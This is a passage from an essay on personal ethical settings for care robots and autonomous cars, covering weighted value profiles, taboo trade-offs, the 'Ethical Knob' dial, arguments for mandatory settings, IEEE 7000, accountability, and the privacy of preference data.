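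Choices also do not always reveal a settled view. Rabinowicz notes that people who must choose sometimes do so without resolving the conflict between their reasons. Raz, whom Boot quotes, calls revealed preferences "a very incomplete and misleading clue to people's valuations". If the daughter chose A over B one day and B over A+ the next, her first choice would imply a safety weight of at most 0.50 and her second a weight of at least 0.516. A program that fitted a single weight would have to treat one of these choices as an error, although both are reasonable if her admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6.

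People refuse some trade-offs altogether. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for exchanging something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a boy's expensive liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he finally saved the boy. They thought better of him for deliberating at length when he had to choose between two sick children.

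Raz explains such refusals with the example of someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month, who will probably be indignant. In his view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that people who would never give up a friend for money might gladly pay to gain one. Incomparability works the same way in both directions, so she thinks such people rank friendship far above money.

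The running example mostly avoids taboo trade-offs, because safety, autonomy and privacy all have some claim to be sacred. If the clinic added the cost of the nurse's visit as a fourth dimension, some patients would refuse to give it any weight. Recording this as a weight of zero would misrepresent patients who were objecting to the question itself. The clinic could keep money out of the profile by setting a budget for visits in advance, but the budget would also limit how much safety it was willing to buy.

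Refusals to make a trade-off are not always final. Tetlock reports that some opponents of a market in human organs became less opposed when they learned that it would save lives and that the poor would be protected. An interviewer should therefore ask why a patient refuses a trade-off before treating the refusal as a permanent veto.

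## Who sets the profile, who may change it and who answers for it

A clinic that lends reminder robots to its patients has to decide which parts of a profile the patients can edit. Under the division between hard and soft ethics that Autili and colleagues use, patients could edit only what law and safety rules leave open.

Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, use the same division to design an "individual soft-ethical profile". They accept that the profile therefore serves people with opposite values equally, much as a free press has value whatever it prints. They also accept that stricter laws leave less to personalize, so a profile can be no better than the laws it operates under.

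In their example, a care robot must guarantee its patients' safety, which is hard ethics. It should also adapt to each patient, for instance by not forcing a pill on a woman when that would injure her dignity. But many legal systems let a competent adult refuse treatment, which would make not forcing the pill a matter of hard ethics too. And if everything that affects safety is hard ethics, the patient in the running example has nothing left to decide, because the three options all differ in safety. Whoever decides what counts as hard ethics may therefore have more influence than whoever sets the weights.

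The questionnaire that Donati and colleagues build on has a similar problem. Respondents say what they would do in thirteen everyday situations, such as finding ripe fruit in a private park with the gate open. A person may truthfully answer that they would take some, but an assistant limited to soft ethics could not act on that answer where the law forbids taking the fruit.

### Which fields the patient could edit

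For the clinic's file, a reasonable division might be:

| Field | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The patient |
| Vetoes | The patient can add some, such as "never tell my daughter", but cannot remove the clinic's |
| Tie-break, and whom to ask in doubtful cases | The patient, from choices the clinic offers |
| Minimum total, grounding, scale, situations covered | The clinic, after telling the patient |
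| Legal duties before weights | Neither |
| Audit record | Neither; the patient can read it |

Setting the weights gives the patient little control over what the robot does if the clinic can change the profile's other fields unnoticed. Under the patient's weights, silence scores highest, at 0.84. If the clinic raised the minimum total from 0.40 to 0.90, no option would reach it and the robot would call the nurse.

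The clinic could get the same result by changing scores in the grounding. It might decide that a message to a nurse hardly affects privacy (0.9 instead of 0.2) and still respects the patient's refusal (0.8 for autonomy instead of 0.2). Telling the nurse at once would then have the highest total, 0.87, without any change to the patient's weights. Patients therefore need notice of any change that alters what the robot would do, whichever field it is in.

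### A dial for cars

Personal settings are more controversial in cars, where one person's setting can kill someone else. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a dial that controls what a car does in an unavoidable accident. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimizes deaths.

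In a second version, the dial turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* and a third party's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that death and chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and driving on would kill a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. Swerving scores 0.30 and driving on scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

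Few passengers could tell from the number what they had agreed to. The formula implies that, at a setting of *x*, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger any risk of death above (1 − *x*)/*x*. That threshold is 67 percent at a setting of 0.6, about 5 percent at 0.95 and about 1 percent at 0.99. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would tolerate settings that favour the passenger as heavily as 0.95 or 0.99. They would let each legal system set a maximum, and would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the dial went past that maximum.

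Contissa and colleagues defend the dial mainly on grounds of liability. A driver who kills to save their own life may be able to plead necessity. A programmer is in no danger, so this defence may not be available, and they think no jurisdiction would excuse programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. The dial gives the choice back to the person whose life is at stake, though that person might still have to pay damages and a higher insurance premium. If the passenger is not in danger, the dial has no effect and the car minimizes deaths.

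### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would make everyone worse off. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarizes their example, in which three people travel in two cars and the people in one car must die. On average, 1.5 people die if cars protect their own passengers, compared with one if cars minimize deaths. These figures follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to control the outcome. A car that protects its own passengers then kills one person if it carries two, and two if it carries one.

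On the same assumptions, a driver called Johanna, who is equally likely to be any of the three people, has these chances of dying in a dilemma:

| | Others minimize deaths | Others protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimizes deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects her own passengers | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car decides, which is one-sixth of dilemmas. The selfish setting then saves her life, so it lowers her risk by 1/6 whatever the others do. If everyone reasons the same way, each person faces a risk of 1/2 when it could have been 1/3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for all. According to Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require all cars to minimize harm to everyone affected.

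Surveys suggest that people have such preferences. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites research in which 76 percent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their willingness to buy was 50 for a car that protected them and their family and only 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

The mandatory setting benefits everyone only if nobody knows who will be travelling alone, which weakens the argument. In this example, someone who always drives alone has a 1/2 risk of dying in a dilemma with selfish cars and is certain to die in one under the mandate. For someone who always travels with a companion, the mandate reduces the risk from 1/2 to zero. Gogoll and Müller could still defend the mandate to the solitary driver as fair or as saving more lives, but not as in that driver's own interest.

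The mandate could also increase deaths by discouraging people from buying self-driving cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* calls this possibility the "utility paradox". Suppose there would be 100 deaths a year if all traffic were human-driven and 10 if it were all self-driving, one of them in a dilemma. If half of all traffic is self-driving, the mandate saves one-sixth of a life per year. That gain disappears if the mandate reduces the self-driving share from 50 to 49.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but dilemmas are probably rare enough that the effect on sales matters more than the setting.

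The game also leaves out every setting between the two extremes. A legal limit on how selfish a setting can be would prevent the worst results and still leave some choice. Higher premiums for selfish settings would also change the payoffs, although wealthy passengers could then pay to be safer while putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He expects personal settings to be mostly selfish, and he objects that a mandatory one would have the state use some people merely as a means to save others. He adds that a public policy of sacrificing people, like a lottery that picked healthy people to be killed for their organs, might spread enough fear to outweigh the lives saved. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing between lives. But the designers of such a car still decide what it does in an emergency and how it divides small risks between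 its passengers and nearby cyclists on ordinary trips, even if they don't call this an ethics setting.

The case for a mandatory setting is much weaker in the patient's home, because the patient's setting mainly endangers the patient. The case applies again when patients share a resource, such as a night nurse. If every family set its robot to report the slightest delay, the nurse would get so many messages that urgent ones had to wait. Each family would gain a little from its own earlier alerts, but all of them would get slower help. The clinic therefore has a good reason to decide for everyone which delays are too minor to report.

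### What IEEE 7000 requires

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE approved IEEE 7000, a standard process for considering ethical values during design. Dansk Standard's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the Danish edition of the international version, mentions a manufacturer building a care robot for a nursing home as a suitable user. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the process works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

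1. **Eliciting values.** A broad group of stakeholders considers what good and harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which principles the team wants to preserve. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team can add one from the local culture's own tradition.
2. **Ranking them.** The team groups the answers into clusters, each around a core value. Top management judges how important each value is to the system, and the team then checks the ranking against the law and international guidelines.
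3. **Tracing them.** The team turns each aspect of a core value into a requirement and records it in a *Value Register*. For privacy, one requirement might be that users can give consent easily, based on information that a layperson understands. Engineers derive technical features from these requirements and can attach thresholds to test.

The process produces a list of priorities and does not ask for numeric weights. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values. Spiekermann and Winkler don't want core values treated as trade-offs, which is reasonable when a team can design a product that serves several values at once. But when someone refuses a dose, a robot must either send the message or not. A clinic could follow the whole process, rank safety above autonomy, and still not know how much added safety justifies overriding a refusal.

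Other design guides do use numbers. In IoF2020's *Which values are most important?*, developers score each value for each group of stakeholders, giving ownership, for example, 10 for farmers and 1 for policy makers. This is quick, but the developers' scores for farmers are only guesses unless the farmers confirm them.

IEEE 7000 is more useful for finding the dimensions. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of common values named privacy as the main issue. The other group talked to customers and found that the customers cared most about getting help and would share their location in return. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a clinic should let patients describe their concerns before showing them the headings "safety", "autonomy" and "privacy".

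The ranking leaves a lot of power with management. Spiekermann and Winkler list seven criteria for it, including that the organization does not use people merely as a means and that its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities. Several concern the system or the organization as a whole, so they hardly help to decide whether privacy should rank above helpfulness. Patients take part in the process, but managers can still rank the patients' main concern low.

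### What a written profile makes possible

Suppose the robot does not report a refused dose and the patient ends up in hospital. With a written profile and a record of its versions, the daughter can find out which weights were in force that night, who approved them and when. She can also compare the file with one from another home where the robot called the nurse. If the weights match but the groundings differ, she knows the patient's values do not explain why the robots acted differently.

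She can then make a specific complaint to the right person:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A sensor recorded the dose as taken | Whoever supplies or maintains the sensor |
| The safety score for silence was too high | Whoever wrote or approved the grounding |
| The file misstates what the patient wanted | Whoever conducted the interview |
| The robot did something illegal | The clinic and the manufacturer |
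| Everything worked as the patient chose | The patient, if they understood the choice |

This division of responsibility is moral, and the law may divide it differently. Applying it also requires better records than most systems keep. Autili and colleagues want a record of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each change in behaviour, but they list how to trace decisions back to people's input over time as an unsolved research question.

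Critics can object that the numbers make a disputed choice look like a measurement. A report that silence scored higher than sending a message, 0.84 to 0.36, looks exact, although someone had to judge how much a message would reduce privacy. The figures can also protect the designers from blame. Contissa and colleagues count it as an advantage that their dial adds almost nothing to the liability manufacturers already have for ordinary cars. But the manufacturer knows far better than the passenger what a setting of 0.6 will do, and it would be unfair to shift responsibility to the passenger without sharing that knowledge.

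A clinic can reduce this risk by recording how it obtained each weight, what range the patient would accept, and which manager approved the grounding. If someone disputes a score, the manager should have to give reasons for it beyond the fact that it is in the file. Following IEEE 7000 does not excuse the manager from this, because the standard warns that it cannot guarantee an ethical system and that the result depends on the moral choices of the people who use it.

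### Whether people understand their settings

The last row of the responsibility table depends on what patients understand, and there is little evidence about that. The surveys about cars ask which setting people would choose or buy. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports striking differences between Britain and Japan, and most British respondents wanted cars that prioritise either saving the most lives or protecting their own family. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces the abstract of a paper on six online studies, whose participants approved of cars that sacrifice passengers for the greater good but would rather ride in cars that protect their passengers.

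These answers concern imaginary purchases and easily understood labels such as "save the most lives". No published study appears to test whether people living with a weighted profile can predict its effects or get a decision changed. A clinic could easily test prediction by showing patients their own weights and a few situations, asking what the robot will do, and counting the correct answers. If most patients guess wrong, their consent to the profile means little.

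### Revising a profile while the robot runs

Patients' values and circumstances change, so a profile may become wrong after it is approved. Autili and colleagues use the term *ethical meta-requirements* for the rules that would govern revisions at run time. They also leave open how to update a profile from feedback without exposing the system to manipulation or violating privacy.

Learning from behaviour is especially risky in care. Donati and colleagues point out that a kind person may act with frustration or detachment in a stressful job, so behaviour doesn't always reveal a person's usual values. If a patient refuses three doses in a bad week, a program might raise the weight on autonomy as if the patient had come to value it more, when the patient may have refused because of nausea or confusion. The higher weight would make the robot less likely to call the nurse, even though the illness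 behind the refusals makes a call urgent.

Small automatic changes can add up as well. Suppose the program may change the patient's safety weight by up to 0.02 a week without approval. In sixteen weeks the weight could rise from 0.20 to 0.52, and the robot would report refusals it used to keep secret. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last version the patient approved. The clinic could also run every new version on a fixed set of cases and ask the patient whenever a choice changes.

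The patient should approve new weights, and the clinic should approve new groundings and vetoes and explain them to the patient. The daughter should have no right to edit the patient's weights unless she has legal authority to decide for them. If the patient may be confused, a clinician should check before a change that reduces safety takes effect. The patient could agree to this delay in advance, while well. Otherwise, the clinic might be tempted to treat every change it dislikes as a sign of confusion.

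### The profile as personal data

Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data, whether people fill in a questionnaire or a system infers the profile from their behaviour. In their view, responsible use requires informed consent that people can withdraw. In the running example, if a patient withdrew consent and the robot fell back on the clinic's weights, it would start telling the nurse about refused doses. Patients who wanted to keep refusals private would therefore have to leave their data in the system. To avoid this, the clinic should let patients keep simple rules, such as "ask me before you message anyone", without storing a profile.

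Accountability and privacy also conflict. An audit record of why the robot stayed silent shows that the patient refused a dose. If the daughter can read it whenever she likes, the refusal is not private. In the complaint described above, she should therefore need legal authority or the patient's permission to see the record.

Donati and colleagues would keep the preferences in software that the user owns, or with a third party the user trusts, and have that software deal with other systems. The robot could then send the three options to the patient's device and receive only a choice. The clinic would never hold the weights, though it could estimate them if it saw enough of these choices.

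The same profile can help someone influence the person it describes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that people are likely to find responses fitted to their values more persuasive, and that improving the method cannot remove this risk because the ability to persuade comes with the ability to personalize. For a patient who puts autonomy first, a robot could present the medicine as a way to stay independent and out of hospital. This may be good advice if it is true and the patient knows why the robot chose that argument. A drug company could use the same argument to sell a treatment the patient does not need.

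Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest telling users when a system has tailored content to their values. Disclosure lets patients treat what they hear with more caution, but a patient who hears the same notice every day may start to ignore it. A stricter rule would let the robot use the profile to choose its actions but not to word its attempts to change the patient's mind. The clinic would lose some effective reminders, but patients could state their values without giving the robot a better way to overcome a refusal.
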